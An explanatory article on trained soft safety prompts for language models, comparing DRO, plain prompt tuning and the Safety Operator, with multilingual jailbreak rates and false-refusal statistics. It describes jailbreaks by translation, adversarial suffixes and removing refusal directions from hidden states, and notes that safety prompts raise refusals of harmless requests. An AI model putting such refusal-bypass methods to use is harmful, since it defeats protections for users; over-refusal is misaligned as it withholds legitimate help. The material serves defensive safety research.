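# Learned soft safety prompts against jailbreaks, and whether they work across languages

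## What is a soft safety prompt, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A soft safety prompt is a short block of numbers placed before a user's request to make a large language model more likely to refuse if the request is harmful. Training sets these numbers without changing the model itself. The block works like a written instruction, such as "do not help with anything dangerous", but it is made of numbers that people can't read. It is appealing because it takes fewer resources than retraining a chat model to be safer, which requires a lot of data, computing power and checking. It is also small enough to send by email. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in Irish or Bengali, and researchers have tried using soft safety prompts to fix this too.

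### From words to vectors

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Every embedding in a model has the same length, called the width. The width is 4,096 in a typical model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A request of n tokens enters such a model as a table with n rows and 4,096 columns. The network's layers transform those rows in turn, and the top layer produces a prediction of the next token.

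The usual way to make a model more careful without retraining it is to put a text safety prompt before the request. This is an instruction in ordinary words, typically part of the system prompt, which the operator of a service writes and users rarely see. How well it works depends a good deal on the wording. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three such prompts on eight open chat models, using 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones. Mistral-Instruct v0.1 complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with the official Llama 2 safety prompt, and 55% with a shortened version of that prompt. On several of the other models, though, the short version did about as well as the long one.

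Finding a good safety prompt by hand is therefore trial and error, and a prompt that suits one model may fail on another. But a model turns the words of a prompt into embeddings before it processes them, so a trainer can skip the words and adjust the embeddings directly. These adjustable embeddings form a matrix P with L rows, each as wide as the model's embeddings. The trainer stacks P on top of the request's own embedding matrix X and feeds the result, [P; X], to the model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed this method for ordinary language tasks such as answering questions in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, and called it "prompt tuning".

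P is trained in small steps. At each step, the trainer runs the model on some examples with P in front and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from what the trainer wants. In the simplest version, the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the desired answer, such as a refusal. The trainer then works out how the loss would change if each number in P changed slightly, and adjusts them all a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, gradient descent, is also used to train the model itself, but here it changes only P. The calculation uses the model's weights without changing them, so the model is called frozen.

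A trainer can initialize P with random numbers or with the embeddings of a written safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues started from a written prompt in DRO (Directed Representation Optimization), their method for training a soft safety prompt on English data. During training, the rows of P can take values that don't match any word's embedding. Li and Liang (2021) point out in *Prefix-Tuning* that this makes trained vectors strictly more expressive than a written prompt, which has to use the embeddings of real words.

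A soft prompt is harder to interpret than a written one. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to their trained vectors, the entries near a single vector were often related (several forms of the word "technology", for example), but the sequence as a whole did not read as an instruction. This is a drawback for a safety measure, because an auditor cannot read a matrix and object to part of it, as they could with a sentence in a written system prompt.

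The matrix is small. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained one for Llama-2-7B with 50 vectors of width 4,096. That makes 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model's 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up about 400 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model.

### Prefix tuning and LoRA

Two other methods also keep the original weights frozen during training, and researchers sometimes mix up the methods' names. Arif and colleagues, for example, call their block a "prefix" although it acts only at the input.

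Prompt tuning and prefix tuning both build on the intuition that context steers a model. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" a far more likely next word. Prompt tuning supplies trained vectors only at the input, and the model computes the layers above from them. Prefix tuning, Li and Liang's method, sets trained vectors at every layer, which gives the trainer more control but requires training more numbers. Li and Liang trained about 0.1% as many numbers as their models had parameters. Lester and colleagues report that prompt tuning needs less than 0.01% for models with over a billion parameters.

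LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the model's weights and adds nothing to the input. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn a correction, BA, to a weight matrix W inside the model, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, but B can be a single column and A a single row, so the correction needs only 8,192. After training, an engineer can permanently add BA to W, which produces a different model that runs as fast as the original. Across all of Llama-2-7B, Arif and colleagues count 2.5 million trainable numbers for the smallest LoRA setting and 40 million for a more usual one, compared with 0.2 million for their soft prompt.

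Hu and colleagues criticized prompts of this kind for using up part of the input length. This hardly matters for safety prompts, which take up fifty of the thousands of positions that current models accept.

### Who can use one

Using a soft safety prompt requires a program that passes embeddings directly to the model, so nobody can type one into a chat window. Training one by gradient descent also requires access to the model's weights. The company that runs a closed model can do both, as can anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A business that rents a model through a text-only interface can only use a text safety prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, sort published defences by whether they work independently of the model they protect, and they put DRO among those that do not. By that criterion, a plain written reminder to behave responsibly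 is model-independent.

Arif and colleagues describe an arrangement in between, where a vendor trains the block and ships it, like a software patch, to customers who run the model themselves. Whoever runs the model can leave the block out, so a soft safety prompt protects a service from its users but doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights from misusing them.

### Jailbreaks and how to count them

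A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request. Some jailbreaks are elaborate and use role-play or encoded text, while others only translate the request into another language. Jailbreaks by translation can be unintentional, because a person writing in their own language may bypass a safeguard that works in English.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and defenders want it to be low. If a model gives 7 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, the rate is 7%. Most studies use another language model, called the judge model, to decide which answers count as harmful. Not all studies use the same judge, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, while *Multilingual Collaborative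 Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the much smaller Llama-Guard-2-8B.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so tests should also measure false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests (some papers say over-refusal). In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-2-chat never complied with a harmful question, with or without a safety prompt. Adding the official prompt therefore made the model no safer on that test, but it made the model noticeably less useful by raising its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

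The same trade-off appears in newer models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to well under 1% of the harmful requests in the study and refused almost 32% of the harmless ones. The refusal figure may somewhat overstate how often the model refused harmless requests, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

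### The language gap

Developers have done most of their safety training in English, while models pick up many other languages from the text they train on. In 2023 several groups showed that this leaves models less safe in some of those languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put harmful requests to the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of the day. In English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of them and GPT-4 to 0.95%. In three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each less than 0.1% of a large public web crawl), the averages were 14.92% and 10.16%. An attacker can also try several languages and keep whichever works. At least one language drew an unsafe answer from ChatGPT for 45% of the requests and from GPT-4 for 27%.

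*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that Yong and colleagues (2023) achieved a 79% success rate against GPT-4 by translating their requests into low-resource languages. The success rate for high-resource languages was below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

Those models are old now, and the gap has nearly disappeared in many of their successors. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran Deng and colleagues' requests on 13 newer models. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap varied by model, however. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed practically none, while the unsafe rate in low-resource languages was 8.8 percentage points higher for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points higher for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.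 Lee and colleagues also write that the gap stayed within one point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

The widest recent comparison, by Neuwinger and colleagues, covers 60 languages and finds no single pattern, so an operator can infer little about other languages from a good score in English. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated versions. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was about half a percent in both, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. The translated requests also vary the wording and details, so the match is not exact, but those differences are too small to explain Olmo's increase from zero to 13.7%.

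A low attack success rate in a rare language can also mislead. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The open model Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, but it mostly failed to understand the Yoruba requests. Results also depend on the form of the attack. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites evidence that single translated requests in African languages now work far less often than in 2023, while attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeed about as often as in English.

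So the gap persists mainly in certain models, notably small open ones. Zhang and colleagues measured average success rates in non-English languages of 18% on Qwen3-8B and 34% on Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers' tests of multilingual soft safety prompts have also used models of this size.

Most of the evidence in those tests comes from three sets of requests. MaliciousInstruct has 100 harmful questions covering ten kinds of bad intent, mostly in the form "how to do something". AdvBench has 520 harmful commands, though researchers often use only the first 100 to save time. MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built for their 2023 study, has 315 requests in each of ten languages, including English. Native speakers translated MultiJail. Li and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the other two sets into Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish, so some apparent language effects in those versions could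 be due to bad translation.

Their results also show why a written prompt may not be enough. Without a safety prompt, OpenChat-3.5, a small open chat model, gave harmful answers to 79% of the AdvBench requests in English and 57% in Irish. A text safety prompt written in English reduced the English figure to 6% but the Irish figure only to 54%, and with 100 requests per language, a change of three points could be noise. On MaliciousInstruct, the Irish figure rose slightly, from 41% to 45%. Li and colleagues designed MCD (Multilingual Collaborative Defense) to address this gap between languages by training one soft safety prompt on five languages together.

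## How does a safety prompt act inside the model, and how can training improve it?

Before MCD, Zheng and colleagues had trained soft safety prompts on English requests alone. Their method, DRO, came from an experiment on why written safety prompts work. They considered two explanations. The first is that a chat model may be poor at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt may help it do so. The second is that the model may already distinguish them but answer the harmful ones anyway, and the prompt may only make it more likely to refuse. If the second explanation is right, the prompt will also make the model refuse more harmless requests. A possible remedy is to train the prompt to make refusal more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones.

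### Recognizing harm or refusing more

The harmful and harmless questions in the test had to differ in little else, since a model's internal states could otherwise separate the two groups by grammar or length. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions in pairs, each built around one verb. For example, one pair matches "How to dispose of evidence after committing a crime?" with a question about disposing of recyclable materials. Zheng and colleagues dropped pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand and matched the two groups for length. The final 100 questions of each kind averaged about 14 tokens.

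The eight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered every question 20 times under each of four conditions: no safety prompt, the official Llama 2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and the official Mistral prompt. For each question and condition, the researchers also recorded one hidden state, the vector the model computes for the last input token at its top layer. The model predicts the first token of its answer directly from this vector, so it is a natural place to look for what influences whether the model refuses or complies.

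Each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, too many to plot directly, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and plotted each state by its position along the first two. Without any safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed two groups that a straight line could largely separate. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation in these plots or in plots of the third to sixth components, which counts against the first explanation.

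The safety prompts shifted both harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, toward the region where the models refused more often. The models' answers were consistent with this shift. Averaged over the eight models, the official Llama 2 prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 37% to 5% but raised refusals of harmless questions from 1.4% to 7.9%.

These percentages appear to count a question if even one of its 20 answers went wrong, so they make the side effect look larger than it would seem to a user. For Llama-2-chat with the official Llama 2 prompt, the figure was 21%, but the model refused in only 112 of its 2,000 answers to harmless questions, or 5.6%, compared with 2.7% without the prompt.

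The case against the first explanation rests on plots that people judged by eye, and on easy questions, because the selection removed harmless questions that looked suspicious. A later study approached the matter through behaviour alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. One kind stressed refusing unsafe requests, for instance, and another stressed answering directly. They then applied signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the two measures are

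d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. If a new prompt raises those shares to 93% and 31%, d′ is still about 2 but c falls to −0.5. The model now stops more harmful requests, but it is no better at picking them out.

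System prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused (c), with less effect on how well they distinguished harmful from harmless requests (d′). After controlling for the model and how explicitly the prompt was worded, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that favored refusing than under those that favored answering. More explicit wording also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

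This result agrees with the 2024 one and comes from much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only about 30 requests each. Their main statistics also compare prompts only with one another, not with the no-prompt condition. Discrimination changed slightly between kinds of prompt, so the first explanation may be partly right.

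Safety prompts do not always cause more false refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked models to consider the harm of combined pieces of information. The prompt made all three models safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied.

### Finding the refusal direction

DRO turns the second explanation into a training method. It begins with the hidden states from the experiment, 800 in all for each model (200 questions under four conditions), and reduces each one to four numbers:

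g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

Here x is the hidden state, a is the centre of the cloud of points, and the four columns of V are its first four principal components. The method then fits a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a probability from a few numbers:

f_r(x) = w_rᵀ g(x) + b_r

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score f_r(x), which can be any number, into a probability of refusal. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of refusal and a score of 3 to about 95%. Fitting the regression sets w_r and b_r so that this probability matches how often the model refused in its 20 answers. The vector w_r is called the refusal direction because moving a hidden state along it raises the predicted chance of refusal. A second regression, f_h, uses the same four numbers to predict whether the question is harmful, regardless of how the model responded.

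A good fit does not prove that the direction controls refusal. The regression uses hidden states with and without safety prompts, so if the prompts raise refusals for any reason, the fitted direction will tend to align with the way they shift the hidden states. A stronger test is to train a prompt that moves hidden states along this direction and then check how the model answers requests it has not seen.

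### The three losses

DRO initializes the trainable matrix P with the embeddings of a written safety prompt. For each question, let x₀ be the hidden state when the original written prompt precedes it, and x_P the hidden state when the current P does. Training adjusts P to lower a loss with three parts.

The refusal loss depends on how far P has changed the refusal score, Δ_r = f_r(x_P) − f_r(x₀):

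L_r = −l log σ(Δ_r) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(Δ_r))

The label l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, so only one of the loss's two terms applies to each question. The loss falls as the refusal score rises above its starting value for a harmful question, or drops below it for a harmless one. Subtracting the starting score cancels the constants a and b_r, leaving only the movement along the refusal direction.

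The harmfulness loss, L_h, has the same form but uses the change in the fitted harmfulness score, Δ_h = f_h(x_P) − f_h(x₀). The loss is low when this score rises for harmful questions and falls for harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues added it to preserve the model's ability to tell the two apart.

Both of these losses look at only four of the 4,096 dimensions. Training on them alone could scramble the rest of the hidden state, which carries what the model needs to write a sensible answer. The third loss therefore penalizes movement in all the other dimensions:

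L_U = ‖Uᵀ(x_P − x₀)‖² / n

The columns of U are directions at right angles to the four principal components and to each other, and n is the width of the model. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the total movement is the squared movement within the four components plus the squared movement outside them. L_U is the second part divided by n, so P can still move a hidden state freely within the four components. The full objective is

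L = L_r + L_h + 0.001 L_U

A made-up example shows how the parts trade off. Suppose with the written prompt, a harmful question has a refusal score of 1 (a 73% chance of refusal) and a harmless one has −1 (27%). Before training, no scores have changed, so L_r and L_h are both −log 0.5 = 0.693 and L_U is 0. Suppose training then moves each refusal score by 2 and each harmfulness score by 1 in the right direction, and L_U rises to 20. The table also includes a harmless question that the prompt mistakenly pushes toward refusal.

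| Case | Refusal score | L_r | L_h | 0.001 L_U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either question before training | 1 or −1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Harmful, pushed toward refusal | 1 → 3 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.020 | 0.460 |
| Harmless, pushed away from refusal | −1 → −3 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.020 | 0.460 |
| Harmless, pushed toward refusal | −1 → 1 | 2.127 | 0.313 | 0.020 | 2.460 |

If P pushes both questions toward refusal, as a written safety prompt tends to do, the average loss is (0.460 + 2.460)/2 = 1.460. This is higher than the starting loss of 1.386, so training moves P away from this behavior. If P pushes the harmful question toward refusal and the harmless one away from it, the average loss falls to 0.460.

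The formula is also limited because it uses only the change in score from the written prompt, not the starting score. A harmful question that the model already refuses 99% of the time therefore influences P as much as one that it usually answers.

None of the three losses uses example answers. Training needs only the 200 questions and their labels, and takes 160 steps on two graphics cards. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) later applies a similar idea without a prompt, by changing hidden states while the model runs. The method amplifies refusal when a hidden state points along the refusal direction and amplifies acceptance when it does not.

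### Results in English

Zheng and colleagues tested the trained prompts on MaliciousInstruct and the first 100 AdvBench requests, neither of which they had used in training. The AdvBench commands also differ in form from the "How to" training questions. To measure false refusals, they wrote 100 new harmless questions in the same way as the training questions. They checked general usefulness with AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge model prefers an answer to one from an older OpenAI model. These are the averages over the eight models when training started from the official Llama 2 prompt:

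| | Written prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance on MaliciousInstruct | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Compliance on AdvBench | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 62.5% | 63.5% |

DRO reduced both harmful answers and false refusals, which a general increase in the model's readiness to refuse could not do. Consistent with this, plots of the hidden states show that the trained prompt moved new harmful requests further along the refusal direction and new harmless ones in the opposite direction. DRO also did better than a soft prompt trained on example answers, and it remained effective against one fixed set of adversarial suffixes.

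The average gains depend heavily on a few models. On AdvBench, compliance fell from 62% to 6% for Mistral-Instruct v0.1, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the total improvement. Without that model, average compliance fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Most of the other models had little room to improve because the written prompt already worked well on them. The drop in false refusals came mainly from Llama-2-chat (19% to 5%) and CodeLlama-Instruct (22% to 7%), which had both gone through extensive safety training.

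The false-refusal test was also easy, because its questions came from the same generator and passed through the same filter as the training data. A model with a trained prompt could do well on it and still refuse a harmless request that contains alarming words.

DRO did not preserve usefulness equally well for every starting prompt. The win rate fell from 63.0% to 61.8% with the Mistral prompt, and from 62.6% to 59.6% with the short one. With no safety prompt, it was 65.9%. Each model answered only 100 AlpacaEval instructions, so the one-point gain in the table could easily be noise. Compared with the written prompts, DRO made the models much safer with little or no loss of usefulness, but there is no good evidence that it made them more useful.

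### What each loss contributes

The researchers also trained prompts with one of the three losses removed. Each cell below gives average compliance with harmful requests, first on MaliciousInstruct and then on AdvBench.

| Starting prompt | Before training | Full DRO | Without L_r | Without L_h | Without L_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.8% / 10.3% | 1.6% / 1.4% | 7.8% / 10.0% | 1.8% / 0.5% | 1.5% / 1.0% |
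| Mistral | 11.5% / 13.5% | 1.4% / 2.1% | 9.0% / 12.9% | 2.9% / 2.1% | 1.5% / 1.3% |
| Short | 18.3% / 19.1% | 2.3% / 2.5% | 13.3% / 17.1% | 3.3% / 6.1% | 1.5% / 1.5% |

Nearly all of the safety improvement comes from L_r. Without it, training still pushes harmful and harmless questions apart on the harmfulness scale, but the models comply almost as often as they did with the untrained prompt. Moving a request toward "harmful" therefore does little unless the prompt also moves it toward refusal. This is further evidence for the second explanation, and it is stronger than the plots because the researchers changed how the prompt affected the hidden states and observed the effect on the answers.

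L_h matters much less. Removing it made no consistent difference with the Llama 2 prompt. With the short prompt, removing it raised AdvBench compliance from 2.5% to 6.1%, but Mistral-Instruct v0.1 alone accounted for more than half of that increase. Zheng and colleagues suggest that L_r already does most of what L_h is meant to do, since a prompt can hardly push harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions unless the model distinguishes them.

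L_U protects answer quality. Without it, the models were about as safe or safer, but their average AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%, and Mistral-Instruct v0.1's fell from 60% to 34%. So a soft prompt can score well on a test of harmful requests while making a model's ordinary answers much worse.

### Vectors that still map back to the original words

The trained vectors start as the embeddings of a written prompt. To see what words they stand for after training, Zheng and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each vector. For 18 of the 24 trained prompts (eight models with three starting prompts each), this recovered the starting text exactly. The other six differed from it in one to three places.

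Training moved the vectors only slightly. The average distance between a trained vector and its starting embedding was between 0.38 and 0.90, depending on the model and prompt. In a model with a width of 4,096, a distance of 0.5 means that each number in the vector typically changed by about 0.008. This is too small to bring a vector closer to another word's embedding than to its starting one. But a safety prompt contains dozens of these vectors, and the model's layers combine all of them when they compute the last hidden state. Because the changes were all chosen to lower the same loss, together they can have a large effect on behaviour.

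Reading the words of a trained prompt therefore shows almost nothing about what training did. One of the six altered prompts was the Llama 2 prompt trained for Mistral-Instruct v0.2. It originally included the instruction that answers "should not include any harmful" content, but after training the vector for "not" was closest to "have". Read literally, the instruction had lost its negation, yet the model complied with only 1% of the harmful requests on each benchmark.

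Lester and colleagues' trained vectors did not read as an instruction, so an auditor could at least tell that the text was not a reliable guide to their effect. A DRO prompt is easier to misjudge because it translates back into the familiar text of a harmless-looking system prompt. The same would presumably be true of a prompt trained to weaken a model's safeguards by swapping the labels in L_r. Zheng and colleagues raise this possibility but report no test of it. They expect such a prompt to damage the model's general ability, since it would work against the distinction the model already makes.

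### How much depends on the fitted regression

DRO depends on the quality of its refusal direction, which comes from a regression on 200 questions. Zheng and colleagues tested this sensitivity by replacing the harmful training questions with AdvBench commands while keeping the harmless "How to" questions. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. They suspect that the regressions had partly learned to distinguish commands from questions, in which case training would have pushed ordinary commands toward refusal too. When they fitted the direction using only one written prompt and then trained a different one, compliance was 4.1%, compared with 2.3% when they used all three written prompts.

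DRO also uses only the top layer's hidden states, which may be poorly suited to handling harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat layer by layer. Harmful requests and the harmless ones that models tend to refuse were easy to distinguish at layer 13 of 32, but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. DRO's training questions could not have revealed this problem because they excluded most harmless questions that sound dangerous.

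Chen and colleagues then retrained parts of the model to reduce false refusals. On XSTest, a standard test, retraining layers 12 to 22 raised compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming from 80% to 95%, while retraining only layers 23 to 32 raised it to 81%. Because they changed the model's weights rather than a prompt, this is only indirect evidence about what a better soft prompt should target.

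### The Safety Operator

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, developed a way to train safety prompts that needs no regression and reads many layers. Each layer of a language model has a feedforward part, which processes the vector for each token separately. They compare the vector that enters it at the last token of the request without the safety instruction, A_clean, with the one that enters it when the instruction is present, A_safe. The same change could come from multiplying A_clean by a matrix:

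S = I + (A_safe − A_clean) A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

This matrix is the safety operator. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, so if the instruction has no effect, S = I. In general, S stretches space along a single direction, by a factor called its eigenvalue:

λ = (‖A_safe‖ / ‖A_clean‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If A_clean is (3, 4) and the instruction changes it to (3.6, 4.8), the vector grows by a fifth and keeps its direction, so λ = 1.2.

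Training makes λ large for harmful requests and brings it close to 1 for harmless ones. The loss averages −λ² over harmful requests and adds the average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless ones, multiplied by a weight ρ that the trainer chooses. In the example, a harmful request would contribute −1.44 and a harmless one about 0.19ρ. Raising ρ makes the prompt less strict, so it interferes less with harmless requests. The main experiments averaged this loss over the upper half of the layers and added a penalty to keep the trained vectors near their starting embeddings.

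DRO pushes harmless requests further from refusal than they were with the written prompt, and its loss sets no limit on how far. For the same kind of request, Dherin and colleagues aim for the state the model would have been in with no safety instruction. But λ = 1 guarantees this only if A_safe and A_clean also point the same way. They report that the cosine of the angle between the two stayed above 0.9 in practice. At exactly 0.9, an instruction with λ = 1 would still change the vector by almost half its length, so a harmless request could end up some way from its original state without the loss reflecting the difference.

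λ measures how strongly the instruction acts on the model and isn't specific to refusal, so the method relies on an instruction that makes the model refuse. DRO's regression is rougher in some ways, but it learns from the model's actual refusals.

Dherin and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma 3 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They extended the JailbreakBench benchmark to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and split the pairs equally between training, selecting promising versions of the prompt, and the final test. Their version of DRO left out L_h and added a weight ρ to the harmless term. For both methods they tried 16 values of ρ and saved versions of the prompt during training. The last two rows are among the strongest results for each method.

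| Prompt | Harmful answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written instruction | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Safety Operator, ρ = 10 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| DRO, ρ = 5 | 8.9% | 10.7% |

DRO did better on both measures, and its false refusals were about as rare as with no safety prompt. Part of its lead may come from having more versions to choose from, because the comparison reports the best test result for each value of ρ. On the selection set, 137 saved versions of the DRO prompt beat the written instruction on both measures, compared with 11 for the Safety Operator.

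Dherin and colleagues emphasize reliability instead. In the final test, 10 of the 11 Safety Operator prompts (90.9%) still beat the written instruction on both measures, compared with 88 of the 137 DRO prompts (64.2%). This is weak evidence that the Safety Operator generalizes better, because 11 prompts is a small sample and five of them were snapshots from a single training run. On the larger Gemma 3 4B, the Safety Operator's figure was 62.7%, about the same as DRO's on the small model, although the larger model already gave so few harmful answers with the written instruction (2.4%) that further improvement was hard to detect.

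They also found DRO unstable at extreme values of ρ. With ρ = 0 the model refused 62% of harmless requests, and with ρ at 500 or more it gave more harmful answers than it did with the written instruction. The false refusals are weak evidence against DRO, since the Safety Operator also pushed false refusals above 50% when ρ was 5 or less. But the increase in harmful answers is a real difference between the two methods, because large values of ρ only brought the Safety Operator's behavior back toward that of the written instruction.

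Other tests suggest that false refusals may be a wider problem for soft prompts. On XSTest, Gemma 3 1B refused 44% of harmless requests with the written instruction. All 11 soft prompts trained with the Safety Operator raised that rate, to a median of 53%, while some readable or garbled text suffixes trained on the same loss lowered it. DRO causes few false refusals on requests that resemble its training data, but that may not carry over to XSTest either, since Dherin and colleagues did not report its results there.

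Longer prompts also caused problems. Training all of the roughly 380 vectors in a 275-word instruction raised false refusals on new requests by 17 to 45 percentage points in six of the eight versions tested. Training only a 20-vector suffix kept the increase to 6 points or less.

### More than one refusal direction

DRO relies on a single refusal direction. After DRO appeared, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction determines whether a model refuses, which seemed to support that choice. A common way to find such a direction is to average the hidden states for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. To test the direction, researchers remove it by replacing each hidden state x with x − r(rᵀx), where r is the direction scaled to length 1. If r controls refusal, the model should then answer harmful requests, and adding r to the hidden states should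 make it refuse harmless ones.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for cones of directions that pass both tests. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction that lies between two perpendicular vectors. They drew 256 directions from each cone, removed them one at a time and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions worked much less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

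A cone might still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many directions. Perpendicular directions are not always independent, because removing one in an early layer can weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without affecting the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more led to more harmful answers than removing the usual averaged direction. This suggests that the model has several partly separate mechanisms for refusal. However, the researchers trained all the directions on the same target answers, so some may be less distinct than they appear.

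An attacker can influence at least one of these directions with text alone. Wollschläger and colleagues trained text suffixes to suppress a direction that was independent of the averaged one, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. DRO strengthens refusal along one fitted direction and penalizes movement outside four dimensions, so an attack that works through a different direction might get past the trained prompt.

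Alternatively, the separate mechanisms may have merged by the model's top layer, where DRO takes its measurements. One direction there could then represent all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues did not test soft prompts, so their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. An experiment could test this by suppressing each independent direction in turn and checking whether a DRO-trained prompt still makes the model refuse.

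## What else can a safety prompt be trained to imitate?

DRO takes its training signal from hidden states, so it first has to find a suitable refusal direction. A trainer can skip that step by using only text, collecting answers the model should give and adjusting the prompt until the model gives them. How well this works depends largely on where the answers come from.

### Example answers

The simplest version is the plain prompt tuning of Lester and colleagues. For a request with embeddings X and a desired answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

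L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | [P; X], y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how unlikely the next token of the desired answer is under the model, given the soft prompt, the request and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. If the desired answer is a refusal and the model would otherwise comply, most of the loss comes from the first few words, because the rest of a stock refusal is easy to predict from them.

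Zheng and colleagues used this method as a baseline for DRO. Both methods started from the same written prompt and trained on the same 200 questions, and plain prompt tuning used responses that the models themselves had generated. Only the objective differed. These are averages over the eight models, starting from the official Llama 2 prompt:

| | Written prompt | Plain prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
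| Compliance on MaliciousInstruct | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliance on AdvBench | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Compliance on AdvBench with adversarial suffixes | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

Plain prompt tuning beat the written prompt on average, but it made some models less safe. CodeLlama-Instruct's compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% with the written prompt to 7% with the tuned one. With adversarial suffixes, Llama-2-chat's compliance rose from 0% to 27%. Its false refusals still fell from 19% to 5%, the same drop as with DRO.

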